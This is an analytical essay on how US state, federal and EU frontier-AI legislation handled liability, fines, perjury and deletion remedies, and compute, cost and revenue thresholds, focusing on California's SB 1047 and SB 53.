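Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. US transportation officials value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, which would put the loss at $130 billion. Suppose also that the developer could pay at most $20 billion in damages, and that a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by one in a thousand. The precaution would be worth $130 million to society but only $20 million to the developer, so a developer that responded only to liability would not take it.

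There are several replies:

- The gap depends on the company and the disaster. Alphabet could pay far more than a startup, and most companies that can afford a $100 million training run could probably pay for a disaster near SB 1047's $500 million threshold.
- Courts can look for money elsewhere in a corporate group. SB 1047 let them hold affiliated companies jointly liable if those companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably. This would have stopped a developer from hiding its assets, but it could not have created new ones.
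- The state can require insurance. Amodei's August letter mentioned regulation of insurance as one possible incentive. Insurers might inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but they limit their coverage, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price.
- Courts can award more than the actual damage in smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages in this way. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under the state's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough.

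Developers might also escape liability because nobody can prove what their models did. SB 1047 tried to reduce this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced to it. Even so, a lawyer for the victims of a biological attack would have to show that the model materially enabled the attack, and that the attackers had not relied on information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

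Liability therefore does least to deter the largest disasters, which were the main reason for the bill. That weakens Anthropic's argument, though it doesn't show that officials would have prevented those disasters. It supports combining liability with some power to act early. Anthropic accepted such a power for imminent catastrophic risks, so its disagreement with the bill was over how much danger the state should have to show before acting.

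### How SB 53 carried out half of Anthropic's exchange

SB 53 delivered only the first half of the exchange that Anthropic had proposed, less enforcement before harm for more liability after it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty section of SB 53, lets the attorney general fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm occurs. A developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. According to California State Assembly staff, an earlier change exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

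So SB 53 is stricter about honesty than SB 1047 was after August 2024. It also goes somewhat beyond disclosure, because developers must take the precautions they promise. But developers choose what to promise, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less.

Amodei had warned in his August 2024 letter that, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval." He called harder incentives essential and named stronger liability for catastrophes as one option. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which creates no new liability for harm.

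Existing negligence law still applies to developers. SB 53 may help injured people indirectly, because a lawyer can show a jury what precautions a developer promised, or what its competitors promised and it did not. Anthropic made a similar point in July 2024, when it described published frameworks as evidence of what companies consider reasonable care. But under SB 53 a court would have to connect those promises to reasonable care itself. SB 1047 would have written that connection into law, and would have voided contracts that developers used to shift their liability to customers.

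SB 53 is closer to what the California Chamber of Commerce wanted than to what Anthropic proposed. The Chamber had argued in 2024 that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and SB 53 neither sets a general standard of care nor makes developers newly liable for misuse. This similarity is good evidence that the Chamber got what it wanted, but weaker evidence that it caused the result, because the veto and the expert report came between its argument and the law.

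### New York's release ban

New York lawmakers revived the release ban when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The version they passed prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek fines for a violation even if no harm had occurred. In this respect the act was tougher than SB 1047 after its August amendments, though it gave injured people no new right to sue.

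The argument for the ban is that, without it, a company could find that its model was extremely dangerous, publish the finding, release the model, and still comply fully with a transparency law. The main argument against it is that tests cannot yet measure the risk well, so a developer might not know whether a release was legal until a court decided. A vague ban backed by large fines could keep useful and fairly safe models off the market.

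Hochul's chapter amendments removed the release ban in March 2026 and rebuilt much of the act on the model of SB 53. Industry groups had opposed the bill, whose published draft included the ban, and the text changed in their favor. It is much less clear whether the ban would have survived without their opposition, because the negotiations were private and Hochul presented the agreement as a way to align New York with California, whose law had no such ban. The companies may have persuaded her directly or benefited from their earlier success in California.

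### Europe kept early enforcement and dropped its liability bill

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties, without having to show harm. For the most powerful models, these duties include assessing and mitigating risks, so the Commission can penalize poor safety work as well as poor disclosure. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw the model. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

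The EU tried and failed to make AI lawsuits easier with the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. Injured people would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the injured person proved a relevant fault, a court could also, in some circumstances, have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. This presumption would have helped claimants because people outside a company can rarely trace how a neural network reached a result.

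In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had called the proposal unnecessary, and national governments had shown little enthusiasm for it. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on it, criticized the decision. The opposition probably contributed, but the EU had also just revised its Product Liability Directive, which gave governments a defensible reason to stop. The revised directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

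Europe thus kept the kind of enforcement before harm that Anthropic had opposed in California. But lawmakers in both Europe and the United States abandoned liability rules written specifically for AI.

### Liability and the duty of care in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, and defects that made a product unreasonably dangerous. Injured people, state attorneys general, and the US attorney general could sue.

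The bill covers AI products generally, and its sponsors emphasized harm to children from chatbots. Liability works better for such cases than for catastrophes because the victims are identifiable and the companies can usually pay. Congress has not passed the bill. A House Democrat has since circulated a draft that would also make it easier to sue AI developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

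In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a proposal closer to SB 1047. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

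"Duty of care" normally suggests liability after harm, since breaching such a duty is one element of a negligence claim. The Senate version would let the commerce secretary act before harm occurs, by demanding proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent it and by sending government auditors to test the developer's products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Requiring developers to prove their precautions resembles the "reasonable assurance" that Wiener gave up in August 2024. Rozen could not determine what would count as reasonable, and the reports did not cover whether injured people could sue for a breach.

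Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, saying existing powers were adequate. By September 29 the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that his committee could not take one up until after the November election.

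## Fines, perjury and orders to delete a model

Opponents of the frontier bills had at least as much success with the size of the fines as with their timing. The March 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer 10% of the cost of developing its model. In September 2025, SB 53 set the maximum fine at $1 million.

### How the figures fell

The March version of Wiener's SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). By July, he had narrowed the base to the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices, as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows. That left out data and other expenses. The August amendments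 kept the same percentages.

Cloud companies got a much larger reduction. The July text required them to check the identity of large customers but set no separate fine for failing to do so, so a cloud company could apparently have owed 10% of the cost of its customer's training run. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, capped the fine at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million for a group of related violations.

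For the RAISE Act, New York's legislature chose fixed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same fines for a $100 million training run, the cheapest that bill covered.

An earlier version of SB 53 carried what California State Assembly staff called an "unspecified civil penalty." A later version allowed fines of up to $10 million, and the final one lowered the maximum to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists that cut among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns." This is the best direct evidence that opposition led to a lower fine, although the staff did not say which opponents had asked for it.

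Hochul's chapter amendments then reduced New York's fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* presents the cut as one of several changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois adopted New York's figures, so a concession in California probably determined the size of the fines in all three states.

### What one developer could owe

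Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power for a training run and has $20 billion in annual revenue. The table gives the largest fine it could face under each measure. The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Measure | First violation | Each later violation | What the fine covers |
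|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | $20 million | $60 million | Any breach of the developer's duties that causes harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $30 million | Breaches of the developer's duties, including the release ban |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Missing documents, false statements, unreported safety incidents, and failure to follow its own safety framework |
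| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | Breaches of duties that largely match SB 53's |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | The failures that SB 53 covers, plus failure to have an independent audit |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose models, including refusal to give the Commission information or access |

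The state measures don't cap a developer's total fines, so the most it could owe depends on the number of violations. Three violations could cost $140 million under SB 1047, $70 million under the original RAISE Act, $7 million under the amended act or the Illinois law, and $3 million under SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law makes clear whether a developer that ignores its safety framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty.

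New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day. New York's limit is the same. Smaller frontier developers in Illinois, those with yearly revenue of $500 million or less, must still publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents, but the main penalty section doesn't apply to them.

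The developer in the example takes in about $55 million a day, so SB 53's maximum fine equals 26 minutes of the company's revenue, and the EU's equals 11 days. Suppose the developer's safety framework promises a test that would delay a new model by a day, and the model will bring in $1.1 million a day, or 2% of the company's revenue. Skipping the test would bring in more than the largest fine California could impose for it. A real company would also worry about bad publicity and about how the broken promise would look in a later lawsuit, and those worries probably do more than the fine to make SB 53 effective.

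### Why Europe kept percentages

The EU already tied fines to companies' revenue. The maximum is 10% of worldwide revenue in competition law and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 also used percentages. Opponents would have had to explain why AI developers should be treated more leniently than other companies.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The final law allowed fines, but on fairly mild terms. The maximum fine for these developers is 3%, compared with 7% for companies that use AI in prohibited ways, and the Commission could not fine the developers until a year after their duties began.

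American states more often set a dollar amount per violation. California's consumer privacy law, for example, originally set the fine at $2,500, or $7,500 for intentional violations. Such fines add up when one bad practice affects millions of customers. But a developer has only one safety framework, and failing to publish it may count as only one violation.

The state laws also require less. A fine of several hundred million dollars is hard to justify for a late document, and the US Constitution forbids fines grossly out of proportion to the offense. But the lighter requirements can't fully explain the lower fines, because the EU also imposes large fines for paperwork. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information about the purchase of WhatsApp.

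Bargaining power probably mattered more. Few developers would give up the EU's market of about 450 million people, and no single official could veto the AI Act. Wiener wrote SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed and after companies had warned that developers would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had attacked SB 1047's percentages as "massive penalties," but Wiener kept them that August and dropped them only in SB 53. So there is good evidence that opponents made California's fixed fine smaller, but much weaker evidence that they caused the switch from percentages.

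### The perjury clause

Fines fall on the company, but SB 1047's perjury clause also put its officers at risk of prison. In the March 2024 version, a developer that claimed the exemption from most of the bill's duties had to certify under penalty of perjury that it qualified. The July text had no such exemption and required every covered developer to certify its compliance with the bill's safety duties each year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign this certification, which had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the safety framework would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked compliance. A developer also had to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model.

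California law defines perjury as willfully stating, under oath or penalty of perjury, something material that one knows to be false. The crime is punishable by two to four years of imprisonment. An officer who honestly judged a model safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed perjury.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 often left out that perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Andreessen Horowitz's interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities "could land a developer in jail for perjury," which was true only if the misrepresentation was deliberate. Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, went further and falsely claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," as quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).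 Y Combinator had a large audience among founders, and more than 140 companies signed its letter against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

Wiener replied on July 1 that "good faith mistakes are not perjury," and that neither harm caused by a model nor a wrong prediction about its performance would count. Brookings agreed and listed the jail claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. But it reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

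Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in its August 2 letter. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that officers would be swearing to judgments about risk, where the line between a false statement and a bad estimate is unclear. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative.

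The firm overstated the risk of prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster, since an honest estimate is not a lie. Its argument about the certification of compliance is stronger. Under California's Penal Code, a person who states something without qualification, and does not know it to be true, is treated as having stated something they know to be false. An officer would have had to certify that the company had put "reasonable safeguards" in place, and a court might later disagree. Courts have accepted an honest belief as a defense, so a conviction would have been unlikely, but a careful officer would have had some reason to hesitate before signing.

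Wiener removed the perjury penalty on August 15, 2024. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, which now went to the attorney general. Brookings wrote that California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government would apply instead, and that the change might make little practical difference.

### How much damage the clause did

The perjury clause let opponents say that founders could go to jail, a vivid claim that was easy to repeat, although prosecutors would seldom have used the penalty. Wiener had to spend part of the summer rebutting the claim. Anthropic, which wanted to keep the core of the bill, listed the removal of perjury among its minor requests and called such terms inessential.

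But removing the clause did little to reduce organized opposition, including from Lofgren and Eshoo. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the changes seemed "more about optics than substance" (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). On September 12, the venture capital trade association NVCA (2024) also asked for a veto.

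The perjury clause was probably never these groups' main objection. It may have mattered more to individual founders, who had no lobbyist to read each new draft and might have kept believing they could go to jail. That effect is hard to measure. The clause probably provoked more opposition than it was worth, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome, because Newsom vetoed a version without it.

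The defeat has lasted, and SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law rely on civil penalties. The new rules are stricter in one respect, however, because the exception for good-faith statements in California and Illinois covers only reasonable ones. A company could owe a fine if an executive sincerely but carelessly gives the public false assurances, even though the executive would not have committed perjury.

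### Deleting a model or locking it away

SB 1047 originally let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to delete a model and its weights. A deletion order, like a shutdown order, required harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The July text set no minimum amount of damage, although a court would probably not have ordered a valuable model deleted over a small loss.

Deletion would have cost the developer in the example far more than a fine. Retraining the model would have cost $200 million at the original prices, ten times the maximum fine for a first violation, and the company would have lost sales in the meantime. Andreessen Horowitz called deletion and shutdown "extraordinary remedies" and warned that startups that had built products on a model could suddenly lose access to it.

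Deletion orders predated SB 1047. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. That order was meant to stop the company from benefiting from data it had used improperly, whereas SB 1047 would have used deletion to remove a danger.

Anthropic (2024) proposed "Full Securing" as a substitute for deletion. The developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store the rest under strict security. Anthropic argued that deleting every copy could irreversibly destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create.

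Secure storage has other advantages over deletion. A court might order deletion based on early evidence that later proves wrong, and an appeal can't bring back a deleted model. Investigators may also need the weights to find out why the model caused harm. But thieves could steal a stored copy, and a developer under commercial pressure would have a reason to argue for its return. If the main danger is theft by a hostile government, deletion is safer. Deletion would do little about an open-weight model, because the July text covered only copies that the developer controlled, and other people would already have the weights.

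Wiener removed the reference to deletion in August but did not adopt Anthropic's substitute. The final text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate," so a judge could still have ordered deletion or the substitute. SB 53 and the Illinois law do not list deletion among their penalties, and the EU's AI Act does not mention destroying a model's weights.

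## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

The duties in these bills apply only above a certain size, which lawmakers have measured by training computation, training cost and company revenue. Each is a proxy for something they cannot measure directly.

Training computation is a proxy for a model's ability, since more computation has usually produced more capable models. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Training cost is a proxy for both ability and resources, since a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford safety tests. But the cost of the same run falls as chips improve. Revenue is a proxy for resources alone. Accountants can verify it easily, but a startup with no sales can train a dangerous model with its investors' money.

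### How the American thresholds changed

As passed by the legislature, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the cost test would leave the vast majority of startups with little or nothing new to do.

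In 2024, the two tests set similar thresholds. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. At first, the computation test would usually have decided which models the bill covered. Once chip-hour prices fell by about 30%, the cost test would have started to exempt some models above 10^26 FLOP.

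The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same two tests. To count as a "large developer", a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. This requirement mattered only for makers of distilled models, which had a lower cost threshold, because any other frontier model already had to cost that much. The requirement made more sense in another State Senate draft, which set the threshold for a single model at only $5 million.

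The Michigan Legislature's pending *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses spending thresholds and has no computation test. It covers a developer that has spent at least $5 million on computing for one foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) and at least $100 million on such models within 12 months. CSIS suggests that these figures were aimed at DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

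SB 53 at first used only a computation threshold to determine which developers it covered. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September the revenue threshold was $500 million, and the committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. But the September text also imposed a few basic duties on developers with less revenue, including those under $100 million, which the July amendments would have exempted completely.

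A less conspicuous change on the September list narrowed the set of models covered. The July text had applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, although the developer could exclude some by explaining why they posed too little risk. The final law covers only models that individually exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Hochul's chapter amendments then replaced New York's cost test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as narrowing the group of developers with the full duties. That is true for startups. One that spent $150 million on a training run and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty under the original act, but has only the basic ones under the amended act. However, the change can add duties for big companies. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model above 10^26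 FLOP for $80 million would have been exempt from the original act, but has every duty under the amended one.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois adopted the same tests. A rival Illinois bill had a broader definition, covering any model that either exceeded 10^26 FLOP or cost more than $100 million. Developers had less reason to object to this breadth because the bill would have protected them from liability for catastrophic harm if they met its conditions.

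### Which duties fall on which tier

*California SB 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a "frontier developer" as any company that trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the full duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

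| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
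| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law divide these duties in the same way, and Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent audit. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded startup could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a safety framework, and it would not owe those fines if it failed to report an incident.

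The argument for the exemption is that compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's budget. But any company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP has already raised a lot of money. The lower tier makes more sense as a way to encourage competition than as a judgment that smaller companies' models are less dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens. The usual six operations per parameter for each token (about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters) give a total of

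6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These figures are close to those Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. On H100 chips, the run would take about 25 million chip-hours and cost about $50 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Measure | Computation test | Money test | Is the example covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | No |
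| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the full duties only | No |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | None | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | None | At least $5 million for one model and $100 million within 12 months | Only if the company spent another $50 million on foundation models that year |

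The company's revenue makes no difference in this example because the model falls below the computation threshold in all three state laws. Under Michigan's bill, a computing price of $4 an hour would bring the cost of the run to $100 million, and the bill would cover the company because of this model alone.

The company could also pass the threshold later, because the three state laws count the original training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) or other material modification by the developer. If the company used a further 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

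The EU also has a lower tier, which CSIS puts at 10^23 FLOP, for basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk," though the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, dataset size, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

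### How many models the laws cover

The most recent count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computation developers use. According to CSIS, Epoch's data in May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the strictest EU duties would reach about six times as many models as the American laws.

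CSIS concluded that SB 53's full duties would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, but that is probably an undercount. Most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch has to estimate training compute from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training, and sometimes there are too few clues for a reliable figure. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, although none of its models was among the three models counted.

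Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but cites projections that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computation they used, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that says nothing is exempt or breaking the law. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will help somewhat, because it requires a state office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed their ownership statements. The EU goes further by requiring providers to notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP.

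### Newsom's argument against a size threshold

Thresholds were at the center of the message in which Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047. His argument had three premises:

1. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.
2. A law that covers only the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
3. Risk depends on use, but SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

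He concluded that California needed rules that followed the evidence and kept pace with the technology.

There is good evidence that small, specialized models can be dangerous. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. The system was tiny by the standards of these laws. Designing a molecule is much easier than making and using a weapon, but the experiment still supports adding rules for such models. It gives no reason to leave large ones unregulated.

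Newsom offered no evidence that a size threshold would mislead the public. His objection would apply to any law that addresses only part of a problem, including the dozen or more narrower AI bills he said he had signed in the previous 30 days.

The premise that risk depends on use is right for many ordinary harms. The same model is riskier when it helps diagnose patients than when it writes advertisements, and a state can regulate hospitals. The premise is much weaker for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed, because a terrorist will not obey rules about permitted uses. thezvi argued that people can quickly turn a sufficiently general model to any purpose. He also objected to Newsom's claim that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions." Developers would have assessed the model as a whole, not each customer's use of it.

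Newsom called for adaptable rules but did not mention that SB 1047 required a state agency to update the computation thresholds every year.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, does not account for how customers use a model, and added a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties. His objections to SB 1047 on these grounds apply at least as strongly to SB 53.

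The argument that Newsom was sincere starts with the two bills' different requirements. A badly placed threshold does less harm in a law that mostly requires disclosure than in one that bans releases and exposes developers to damages. Newsom also said in 2024 that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he convened experts as he had promised. They accepted thresholds as long as lawmakers could revise them. SB 53 includes a yearly review and a finding that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The policy analyst Dean Ball was the only person thezvi could find who took at least some of the message as genuine.

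The case that the argument was a pretext is that it fits poorly with Newsom's other statements. According to thezvi, he had warned only weeks earlier that the bill could have a "chilling effect," a worry about too much regulation rather than too little. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, thought nobody in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. She said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups. Another critic, Michael Cohen, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

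When he signed SB 53, Newsom spoke of protecting communities while letting the industry thrive. "This legislation strikes that balance," he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. This suggests that he objected more to how much SB 1047 demanded than to which models it covered. He may well have believed that small models can be dangerous, but that belief seems unlikely to have decided the veto. Piper blamed pressure from lobbyists and may be right, but the veto message can't confirm it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued for regulating uses of AI before Newsom did, but that argument did not shape the law he signed.

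### Who may change a threshold

A threshold written in 2024 can become outdated quickly, so most of these measures provide for changes. The dispute was over whether officials could make those changes or only the legislature could.

SB 1047 let California's Government Operations Agency raise or lower the computation thresholds from 2027, subject to approval by a new state board. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. The bill would therefore not cover a new model trained from scratch for less than $100 million, however low the agency set the computation threshold. This answered part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that officials would have too much discretion over which models the bill covered.

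The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but only for well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. CSIS thought this might have eased the concern about small models that Newsom raised in his veto message.

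By September the bill no longer included the regulatory power. The final law has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The committee attributed this change, too, to opponents' concerns, and the case for that explanation is unusually good. Newsom's experts had recommended that policymakers be able to update thresholds quickly and even replace the metrics. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their report, so he had good reason to keep that power.

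Companies had a reasonable argument against letting a regulator lower the threshold at will. A training run takes months to plan, and a developer needs to know in advance which rules will apply. A lower threshold might catch companies that had budgeted on the assumption that they were exempt. Elected legislators are also more accountable than a regulator for extending a law to new businesses. But a bill to lower the threshold would face the same lobbyists and possible governor's veto as any other bill, and it could take a year or more to pass while the technology changes.

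New York and Illinois followed California's final approach. New York's office may recommend changes in its annual report, beginning in 2028. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, but the act does not expressly let it change the thresholds. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state's emergency management agency may recommend updates in reports that start by 2029. The Michigan bill has no procedure for updates.

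The EU kept the flexibility that California gave up. The Commission can amend the computation threshold without new legislation, and it can designate individual models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold.

Opponents may come to regret part of this victory, because a regulator could have raised the American threshold as well as lowered it. If more than 200 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, many of them will be far behind the frontier, and their developers will need a new law to be exempt. The revenue test will soften the effect for small companies but not for large ones.

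### Efficient models and computation after training

A computation threshold works well only if models below it are less capable than those above it. That has become less reliable since 2023.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take only 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later.

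When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it performed about as well on many reasoning tests as o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, even though R1 was trained with less compute than either the EU's or California's threshold. Its base model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Further training to produce R1 added relatively little.

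The largest developers also now use much more computation for reinforcement learning after the initial training, and the state laws already count this. They let models work through a problem at length before answering, which can greatly improve the results. No threshold counts that computation, because it occurs each time someone uses the model rather than during training. One copy of a model can therefore be much more capable than another, depending on how long users let each one run.

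Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. If GPT-5 fell below 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would require a transparency report for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

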